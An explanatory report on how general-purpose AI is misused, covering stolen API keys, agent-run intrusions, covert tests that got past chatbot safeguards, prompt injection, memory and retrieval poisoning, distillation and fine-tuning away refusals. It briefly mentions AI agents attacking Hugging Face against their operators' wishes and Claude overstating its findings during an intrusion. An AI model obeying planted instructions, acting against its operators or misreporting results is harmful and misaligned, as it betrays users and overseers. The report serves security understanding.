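# How general-purpose AI is misused: systems, models, algorithms and data

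## What counts as misuse of general-purpose AI, and what are the four levels?

General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, such as writing text, generating images, producing computer code and operating a computer. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A spam filter or a number-plate reader does one job, which determines most of the harm it could do, but a general-purpose model isn't limited in this way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives programming as an example, since a system that writes working code can also help someone write malware, which is software meant to damage or break into computers. Technology that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes is called dual use.

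### How data becomes a product

Developers begin with huge collections of data, such as text, images, sound or code, and run a training algorithm on them. The dominant method, deep learning, uses a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between units. When the network gets something wrong, the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance. After enough rounds, the weights hold patterns that no programmer wrote down. Bengio and colleagues explain that in an image model, the early layers might pick out edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

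The result is the model, which does very little on its own. The online essay *AI as systems, not just models* describes a language model as a function that takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next, "just an inert file sitting on disk" until someone connects it to other software. The essay compares the model to a car's engine. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic builds the rest: standing instructions, tools such as a web browser, user accounts, and safeguards, which are measures that stop or detect harmful use. The model and everything around it make up the system.

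Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Copying a finished model's weights costs almost nothing, and fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, costs far less than the original training. People who want to do harm therefore have little reason to build their own model, but they do need access to somebody else's.

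### Deliberate harm, accidents and disputed cases

Misuse means that a person or organisation deliberately uses AI to cause harm or violate rights. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) uses a similar definition, which excludes accidents and incompetence because neither involves that intention. For example, a swindler misuses a chatbot by having it write an advertisement for a fake cure. If the chatbot invents a drug dosage and a patient follows it, the text may be just as false, but this is not misuse because nobody intended harm.

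Unintended bias falls outside the definition for the same reason. A recruitment tool that marks down women because its training data came from years of hiring men is faulty, but an employer who sets it up to reject women is misusing it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an early survey, excludes algorithmic bias as unintentional, and the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) classes it as a malfunction. *Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act similarly lists misuse separately from a model's reliability, fairness, security and autonomy. Misuse also excludes cases where AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) act against their operators' wishes, as OpenAI's did when they attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*).

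Much of the recorded harm from AI is unintended. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classifies 133 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and finds that unreliable outputs and bias are the most common failures. The sample starts in 2019, well before ChatGPT. But the paper calls misuse the most prevalent threat for generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video.

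In this definition, harm is harder to settle than intention, because people disagree about what is harmful. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that misuse is an "undeniably contentious and political concept" and limit themselves to cases that large parts of society would see as harmful. A government that tracks its critics will usually call this security or counter-terrorism. Brundage and colleagues avoid this problem by judging outcomes from the victim's point of view.

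Another way to define misuse is by the provider's intended purpose. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, counts any harmful use that the provider did not intend as misuse, even if the system worked as designed. This test is easier to apply because companies describe what their products are for, but it classifies some cases oddly. A police force that tracks dissidents with software sold for that purpose is not misusing it. A careless user who strays outside the intended purpose counts as a misuser, even without ill will. The test also does little to identify misuse of general-purpose chatbots, which are intended for almost any use. For such systems, deliberate harm to people or their rights is the better criterion, though it leaves some disagreement over whose account of the harm to accept.

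### Using, altering and attacking

Someone who wants to cause harm can use AI as supplied, alter it, or attack AI that someone else relies on. Using it as supplied takes the least skill. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how scammers impersonated several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call and got the worker to transfer $25 million.

Alteration means changing a system, model, algorithm or dataset so that it serves a harmful end, for example by fine-tuning a model until its safeguards stop working. An attack targets somebody else's AI. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center describes how a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could make a self-driving car's software mistake it for a green light. An attack can also take place before the model exists, as in data poisoning, where someone plants material in the training data so that the resulting model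 misbehaves.

Marchal and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and two other Google units, divide misuse tactics into exploitation and compromise. Exploitation covers ten tactics that use generative AI's strengths, such as impersonating a real person, running fake online personas or fabricating evidence. Compromise covers tactics against the AI itself. Some target the model, such as jailbreaking, which gets round the restrictions on what a system will produce. Others target the data, by poisoning it or extracting private training material. The taxonomy places alteration under compromise and calls it "model diversion", which means repurposing a model, often an open one, away from its developers' intended purpose. One reason to separate alteration from attack is that a person who retrains a private copy of a model has not attacked anybody's system, and the people at risk are not the model's other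 users.

Marchal and colleagues collected 191 cases from media reports between January 2023 and March 2024, and nearly nine in ten were exploitation. The most common aim was to sway public opinion (27 per cent), followed by making money from products and services (21 per cent) and fraud (18 per cent). Compromise appeared almost entirely in researchers' demonstrations, with two instances found outside research. One was a chatbot that offered uncensored answers. The other was Nightshade, a tool that lets artists make invisible changes to their pictures to spoil any model that trains on them. Many people would call this use self-defence.

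These proportions probably make alteration look rarer than it was, because journalists notice a fake recording of a politician but have no way of noticing that someone has retrained a model on a private machine. Marchal and colleagues warn that the press underreports covert operations.

### One agency at four levels

Brundage and colleagues grouped AI misuse by what it threatens. Their report, which grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford, has three domains: digital security (hacking and online deception), physical security (drones, vehicles and other machines) and political security (surveillance, propaganda and the manipulation of public debate). It already covered both people who use AI against others and people who compromise AI systems. The domains show the kind of harm but not where in the technology the harmful act takes place, which largely determines who could have stopped it.

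An invented case makes the difference visible. An agency of an authoritarian government wants to find its critics abroad, who write under false names. In the terms of the 2018 report, everything it does belongs to political security. Yet it works in four places:

| Level | What it covers | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| System | The deployed product: a model with its instructions, tools, accounts and safeguards | Asks a commercial chatbot to write monitoring software |
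| Model | The trained model itself, stored as weights | Fine-tunes a downloaded model to pick out hostile posts |
| Algorithm | The method: the training procedure, the objective and the published technique | Borrows a published method for judging whether two accounts have the same author |
| Data | What a model trains on, and what someone gives it to search or analyse | Buys personal data to put names to the accounts |

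Secret services pursued exiles long before AI, so the agency's uplift is a separate question from who controls each step. Uplift means how much more harm the agency can do with AI than with the other means available.

At the system level, the chatbot's provider is in control. It can log requests, block them and close the account, but it has difficulty recognising which requests are misuse. One request is for a program that collects public posts, the next is for a program that sorts posts by topic, and a market researcher might ask for both. The essay *Distinguishing misuse is difficult and uncomfortable* compares this to a shopper who wants duct tape, zip ties, prepaid phones and very large sacks. A shop would notice the four together, but if the shopper buys them one at a time, the shop has to recognise the customer, keep records, connect the purchases and be willing to act. Even a provider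 that manages all this may be too late, because the finished monitoring software runs on the agency's own computers and closing the account does not stop it.

The agency's downloaded model is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall such a model after release and that its safeguards are easier to remove. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can run and alter such a model without a cloud account or access key, and that no provider holds an audit trail. Outsiders would learn of the agency's fine-tuning from a leak, seized computers or its effects. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach them only through the system. Anderljung and Hazell call this structured access, and it no longer restricts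 use if someone steals the weights.

Once a method is published, nobody can control who uses it or withdraw access to it. The agency reads the same paper as people who want to catch plagiarists or expose networks of fake accounts, and nothing about reading it distinguishes the agency from them. Any control has to come before publication. Anderljung and Hazell list some options: researchers can withhold a finding, journals and conferences can require ethics reviews, and governments can in extreme cases put secrecy orders on patents. They expect such measures to be blunt. The measures also conflict with academic practice, because journals often reject papers that come without data and code. An Alan Turing Institute report treats this practice as a security weakness, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers*.

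Control over data is divided among the platforms, public bodies and data brokers (firms that trade in personal information) that hold it. A broker can refuse the agency's next order, but in practice it cannot recover a file it has already sold to a foreign state. The purchase is recorded in the broker's accounts, which no AI company will see. The broker may not know what it has sold, because records that do not look personal can identify people when combined. The draft chapter *How is AI different* makes this point about the data that smart cities collect.

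### Where the levels run together

Distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, starts at the system level and ends at the model level. *How is AI different* describes someone querying a hosted model repeatedly, using the answers to label a dataset, and training a copy on it. If the agency did this with the chatbot's verdicts on which posts are hostile, the provider could see the queries and cut them off. But the stored answers would be data in the agency's hands, and the model trained on them would be a file on the agency's machines. The copy might have only one of the original's skills, but it would be the one the agency wanted, and the agency could keep using it after the provider closed its account.

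Data poisoning also crosses levels. The attacker changes only the data, but the damage spreads to the model's weights and then to every system that uses them. Fine-tuning can cross levels too, since a company may let customers alter a model that stays on its servers, where it can still monitor the changes and undo them. In mixed cases like these, it helps to identify where the harmful change ends up, because that determines who can still remove it.

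The four levels are a working division, and other authors divide the field differently. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between threats from content, threats to models and threats from agents, which highlights how the danger grows once AI can act as well as write. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) classifies business relationships in the industry under headings that include infrastructure, data, models and security.

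The four levels most closely resemble Anderljung and Hazell's list of places where society could restrict harmful capabilities. Their list includes access to models, algorithmic insights and data, but also talent and computing power, which are not separate levels here. Governments can restrict computing power, as the United States did in October 2022 when it limited exports of AI chips to China, partly over the use of AI for domestic surveillance. But such controls mainly affect those who train or run very large models. They would hardly affect the invented agency, since capable open-weight models now run on consumer devices, as Zhang and colleagues report, and fairly light fine-tuning is enough to weaken their safeguards.

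## How are deployed AI systems misused or hijacked?

In most recorded misuse, someone uses a commercial AI product without modifying it, like the hypothetical agency that asks a chatbot for monitoring software. The companies that run these products can see some of this misuse, and several now publish reports on the customers they have caught.

One of the most detailed reports is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm: hacking, surveillance, fraud, covert influence operations, work on conventional weapons, biological misuse and distillation. The operators used Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos-class models, apart from one case of distillation. Safeguards may partly explain this,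 but Mythos also came out only in April 2026, halfway through the period.

Anthropic says that these cases are not typical misuse. It chose the most notable and novel ones, so they cannot show how common misuse is or what an average misuser does. They also leave out misuse that Anthropic missed and all misuse of its competitors' products. They are most useful for showing how an operation works from the inside.

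### Getting access

An operator can open an account, but the account can lead investigators to its owner. Careful operators therefore use foreign phone numbers, a series of short-lived accounts or somebody else's access. Those who steal access usually take an API key, a string of characters that lets a customer's software use a model and is used to bill the customer. Developers often leave keys by mistake in public code, websites and mobile apps, where thieves search for them.

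Anthropic explains that a thief can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense and under the owner's name in the provider's records. A lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026 used only stolen keys for a month. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, took a key from one victim and used it against others for about three weeks.

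Brokers pass stolen keys to resellers, who sell cheap access to leading models and replace each key when it stops working. Some resellers also cheat their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted "Claude" access that secretly ran on a different model, while its software stole the buyers' real Anthropic credentials for resale. Google describes a similar deception in underground services such as Xanthorox, whose sellers advertise an independent model but rely on commercial ones with their restrictions bypassed.

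The trade in stolen keys weakens the provider's simplest sanction, which is to shut off a key. If Anthropic shuts off a stolen key, the paying customer it was stolen from loses access, and the thief switches to another.

### Passing as legitimate work

Commercial models refuse many openly criminal requests, so an operator has to make the work look legitimate. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group did this in September 2025. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. Its operators told Claude they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing a client's defences. They also divided the operation into small technical tasks that looked harmless individually.

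The story was plausible because companies do hire firms to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. These penetration testers make requests that look much like an attacker's. The difference is the client's consent, which does not appear in code. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

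GTG-1002's cover story eventually failed because the activity went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems. By then the group had entered several of its targets' networks.

### From assistant to orchestrator

Until 2025, hackers mostly used AI as an assistant. It drafted deceptive emails or fixed programs, and a person decided what to do with the results. Even in a June 2025 case that Anthropic called "vibe hacking", people still closely directed the intrusions.

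GTG-1002 gave the AI much more of the work. The group built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and aimed it at roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. After people had picked a target, the framework assigned tasks to several copies of Claude, which explored the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. The copies then stopped for a person to approve the break-in. People also gave approval before Claude used stolen passwords to go deeper into the network and before the group decided which data to take.

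Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, with two to ten minutes of human involvement. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first gave the rate in the summary as thousands per second, then corrected it the next day.

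Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90 per cent figure from the speed and volume of requests. The full report does not identify any victims and includes no technical traces for outside investigators to check. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and the group relied mainly on ordinary open-source security tools. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so people had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

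Several operators in the September 2026 report got around that obstacle by letting the agents test their own results. A Chinese-speaking group in Changsha, which included two undergraduates, had agents look for flaws in security products and try out attack code on copies in a laboratory. If the code failed, the agents revised it and tried again, and they kept working while the group's members were away. Tests like this expose false claims of success. In a single month, one of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker.

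A Russian espionage operation used a similar loop to evade antivirus software. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Defenders have long relied on detection to make attackers spend time and money on new tools, and the agents sharply reduced both. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. People intervened mostly to improve the workflows.

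Criminals with less backing worked just as fast. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into one software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work. The activist who relied on stolen keys broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Some operators did not have to design a framework, because free ones such as PentAGI provide much of what GTG-1002 built for itself.

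Anthropic concludes that state hackers now differ from other hackers in intent rather than sophistication. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, partly disagrees. He told Information Age, in *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), that well-resourced states keep an edge in long, targeted operations, while AI saves smaller criminals the cost of hiring a specialist. Anthropic's cases fit his view fairly well. The activist and the extortionists reached many victims quickly, but neither ran an operation as patient as that of the Russian group, which compromised hotel Wi-Fi providers to reach particular guests.

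Greater autonomy does not necessarily mean greater harm. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions, and that none of the operations relied on a technique new to defenders. In nearly all of the operations, people still chose the targets and decided how to profit from what they stole. The agents mainly made each intrusion cheaper, which makes smaller victims worth attacking.

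### An attack without a person in the loop

Google's reports show how quickly attackers' use of AI changed during 2026. In February, Google wrote that attackers were beginning to show interest in building agents. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed attackers had developed with AI. Google found the exploit before a planned mass attack, which it may have prevented. By September, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, criminals had used a team of agents to carry out a mass exploitation campaign in six hours.

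On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported what the company believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system behind it, which Google named "exploit_agent". The system monitors widely used software for security fixes. When one appears, it works out which flaw the fix closes, writes code to exploit that flaw and launches an attack without asking anyone. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state.

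The system runs "without a human in the loop", but a person still had to build it, supply the API keys and decide to use it. It starts from published fixes, so it threatens those who are slow to install them. It is fast but not stealthy, because its tools leave conspicuous traces. It combines commercial models with others that run on the attackers' own machines, so a provider that closed an account would disable only part of it.

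According to the same report, Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may have contributed to the increase, but the count alone cannot show this. Much of what AI produces for attackers is useless. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

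### After the account closes

Anthropic banned the accounts in these cases and shared what it had learned with authorities and other companies. As with the invented agency's monitoring software, a ban does not disable what the operator has already built. The activist, for example, had used Claude to build a search engine for exposing people connected with a political movement, and the search engine could run without Claude once it was built. It combined stolen party records with tens of millions of rows from older data breaches and let anyone on the dark web look people up by name.

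The Changsha group likewise kept a private stock of working attack code. GTG-1002 appears to have handed its access to victims' networks to other teams, which could continue without the accounts Anthropic had closed. A ban is therefore most effective while an operation is still being prepared. Anthropic says it banned several influence operations at this stage, because it could see the material being written before it reached an audience.

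### A covert test of four platforms

Company reports describe the people whom safeguards eventually caught. In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, instead covertly tested the four most used generative AI platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, as users. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a mass-casualty attack and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and replaced their names with letters in the results.

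GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (October 2026) reports that all four AI platforms tested produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Safeguards on every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the testers got past them each time with methods that were already common. GAO then checked the attack plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them viable. Officials from the four companies generally said they would keep improving safety.

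The result is strong evidence that people who kept trying could overcome safeguards on the leading products in early 2026. It is weaker evidence about which product is safest, because each platform faced only one scenario and GAO identifies the platforms only by letter. GAO also had no comparison group working from books and search engines, so the test does not measure uplift. Its staff had experts to check their answers, which a lone attacker may not have.

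### When the owner changes the instructions

The owner of an AI system, or an employee with the right permissions, can also alter the system itself. Most chatbots have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation. Rewriting it takes minutes and changes the answers for every user, with no retraining. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats insiders as a separate class of adversary because they already have access to the prompts and settings, and could switch off logging or other protections.

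Two public examples in 2025 involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 14 May, Grok began replying to posts on unrelated subjects, such as baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a discredited claim that the country's white farmers are being systematically killed. xAI said the next day that an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its review process and violated its policies, but did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

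In early July, xAI itself added an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised on 12 July. However, it attributed the behaviour to other, outdated instructions, which it said an update to the software around the model had activated for 16 hours. According to xAI, these told Grok to be unafraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, which led it to repeat extremist views from X. The company said the underlying model was not the cause.

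If xAI's account is right, the May change was misuse, since someone deliberately made a public product spread a political falsehood. The July episode looks more like negligence, because the company wanted a blunter chatbot and apparently did not foresee the results. Both explanations come from xAI, and only xAI has the records that could confirm them. Users noticed these changes because the results were crude. A subtler slant on a few topics could last much longer, and publishing the instructions would not necessarily reveal it, because a company can publish one version and run another.

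### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an AI agent takes in, such as web pages, emails and documents, so that the agent follows them. Outsiders can write such content even though they cannot edit a company's system prompt. Some authors also use the term for commands that users type themselves, which overlaps with jailbreaking. When the instructions are hidden in outside content, the user is usually the victim.

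Suppose someone asks an agent to read ten lentil soup recipes and list the ingredients they have in common. One cook has added a line in white text on a white background, asking any AI assistant to recommend pineapple with the soup. Human visitors can't see the line, but the agent receives it with the rest of the recipe and may end its answer by recommending pineapple. The user never asked for a recommendation and has no obvious way to tell where it came from.

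The agent makes this mistake because a language model receives the company's instructions, the user's request and the recipes as a single sequence of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to prioritize the company's and the user's words. But the markers are also text in the sequence, and the priority is a learned tendency that the right wording can sometimes overcome. A language model lacks the separate channels that conventional software can use. For example, a programmer can send a database a command through one channel and a customer's name through another, so that the database never runs the name as a command.

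Users often want a model to follow instructions in a document, so training it to ignore them all would not solve the problem. Someone may ask an agent to set up a printer according to the manual, or to deal with the requests in a manager's email. The agent has to judge which instructions the user would endorse, and an attacker can write ones that look legitimate. Dehghantanha finds that cleaning the incoming text and separating it clearly from commands both help, but neither is yet reliable. He advises developers to assume that a model may obey any malicious instruction that reaches it.

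The harm an injected instruction can do depends on what the agent is able to do. A chatbot that only summarises recipes can give bad cooking advice, whereas an agent with access to someone's files and email can leak them. In 2025, researchers found a flaw of the second kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, by manveerc, explains that an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and obtain the recipient's messages, stored files and chats without the recipient clicking on anything.

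In 2026, criminals used the technique in real attacks. A Russian-speaking actor whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 had previously stolen from hotel-booking and financial platforms. The actor planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing environment, causing it to reveal the credentials it held, including keys to several providers' models. The actor immediately switched to these keys and kept attacking that company and others at that company's expense. A follow-up campaign tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It aimed to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to do so failed. Other attackers used prompt injection to steal keys from services built on LiteLLM, a program that connects software to many different models.

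In these cases, attackers hijacked one AI system to steal a key, then used the key to misuse another system at the owner's expense. Successful injections are hard to count because the owner may notice only a large bill, with nothing to show that a planted sentence caused it.

Some attacks on agents do not use prompt injection. In August 2026, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepted a reader's correction about an exploit in which the agent's environment caused the harm and the model never followed instructions from the malicious website. The distinction affects the remedy, because even a model that perfectly separated data from commands would remain exposed to such an attack.

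### Poisoned memories, search results and add-ons

The recipe trick works while the agent is reading the page, but other attacks take effect later. Many agents save notes between sessions, and a planted instruction that gets into those notes can influence later work. If the soup agent records that its user loves pineapple, it may suggest pineapple again a month later, when it is no longer reading the recipe page. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, finds that this delay between planting and effect recurs across many kinds of attack. The delay makes the cause hard to trace, because the session in which something goes wrong may contain nothing suspicious.

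Many companies connect a model to a collection of documents, and software adds the most relevant passages to each question before the model answers. An attacker who can get a few documents into the collection can also steer the answers on a chosen subject. The documents need not contain instructions, since a false statement about a refund policy is enough if the agent treats the collection as reliable. Unlike poisoned training data, such a document does not change the model's weights, so deleting it removes the source of the problem, but any notes or actions it has already prompted remain.

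Attackers can reach an agent through add-ons that users have chosen to trust, including plugins, connections to outside services and "skills", which are packages of instructions and code for a particular task. An agent reads an add-on's description to decide when to use it, so a misleading description can direct the agent's choices before any code runs. The add-on may also contain ordinary malware, which runs with the agent's permissions. In May 2026 Google identified malicious skill packages for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, according to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*.

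The more tools and outside sources an agent uses, the more places an attacker can plant malicious content. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that agents' exposure to attack now extends well beyond what a single user's prompt would reveal. Evidence on safeguards has not kept pace. Truong-Le and colleagues identified 284 distinct attacks and 660 proposed pairings of a safeguard with an attack. Researchers had directly tested only 278 of those pairings, and few showed strong protection.

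## What can be done with a model once someone holds its weights?

Most of the operators described so far depended on a company that could shut them out, but someone who holds a model's weights does not. The weights are the numbers that training has adjusted, and they are stored in files that can be copied as easily as any others. A small language model with 8 billion weights takes up about 5 gigabytes in compressed form and runs on a good laptop. The largest models are much harder to store and run. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly the same as weights), according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, and running the model takes data-centre hardware.

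Once someone holds a model's weights, the provider has no account to ban, no log to read and no way to recall the files. The filters that a company uses to screen requests and answers are separate from the weights. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse, which the holder can change because it is in the weights.

The developer also can't correct mistakes in copies that other people already hold. It can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone install it. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer can act on a breach only if it finds out about it.

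### Open release, leaks and theft

The easiest way to get weights is to download them from a developer that has published them. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent open language models and counts more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. One user or automated program can download the same model many times, so this is not a count of people, and most users presumably have ordinary purposes. Whether open release adds to the danger depends on what else is available to people who want to do harm.

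What someone can do with a model's weights also depends on how capable open-weight models are. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. In February 2026, three Chinese developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had models in the top 15 of a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. If the gap stays this small, the safeguards on a closed model delay access to a dangerous ability by months. After that, people can download a similar model and remove its safeguards.

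Weights can also leak from a company that meant to restrict them. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers only. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, and Meta asked websites to remove them too late to stop them spreading. In January 2024, a customer's employee leaked a model that the French company Mistral had shared for early access. Both leaks came from people who had been given the files, so neither required a break-in.

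A spy or criminal who wanted the weights of a leading closed model would have to get past much stronger protection, but would gain the best model available instead of one some months behind. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack the places where companies keep weights, including hacking and bribing staff.

### Distillation and the dispute over Claude

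Someone who distils a model gets a new set of weights that imitates some of the original's abilities, while the original weights never leave the company. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) made the first detailed accusations. Anthropic said that three companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated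 customers.

The requests could look harmless individually, but they stood out because variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses and technical data attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

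In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run a larger campaign. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 and using its outputs to build Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as Anthropic's most powerful model.

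DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February allegations when TechInformed reported on them, and Alibaba did not reply to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it asked for comment. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, did respond to Kratsios on X. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that Xian said Fable became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record.

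Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built the whole model on Fable's answers, but it could still have used those answers in a last round of fine-tuning, which can take only days.

Other critics questioned whether distillation is theft. In posts on X reported by Shen, several AI experts said that the US officials had not justified their claims and that copyright does not cover a model's output. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He said that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Neither argument applies to the fake accounts, which would break Anthropic's terms of service regardless of the output's legal status.

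In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI backed the accusations in a joint advisory. They named StepFun and Z.AI as well as the four companies Anthropic had accused, and said the Chinese government probably knew. They also said Moonshot had taken a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The advisory contains a mistake about DeepSeek, though. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Anthropic is more specific about how it identified the companies, but it competes with them, and outsiders cannot check its account records.

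The main concern for misuse is that a copy may lose the original's safeguards, which Anthropic thinks is likely. The way distillation works supports this view. A copy learns from the requests the copier chooses to send, and these campaigns mostly asked about reasoning, programming and tool use, which would teach a model little about when to refuse. The copier can still train its own refusals afterwards. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer users away from such topics.

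### Removing refusals

Late in training, after a chat model has acquired most of its knowledge, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place, so a small amount of further training can undo the refusals. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion weights for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

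Many people now remove models' safeguards and share the results. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for such models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026. It looked for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that known makers had published. A language model then sorted the 17,727 candidates. The search found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Compression stores each weight less precisely, so the model fits on an ordinary computer.

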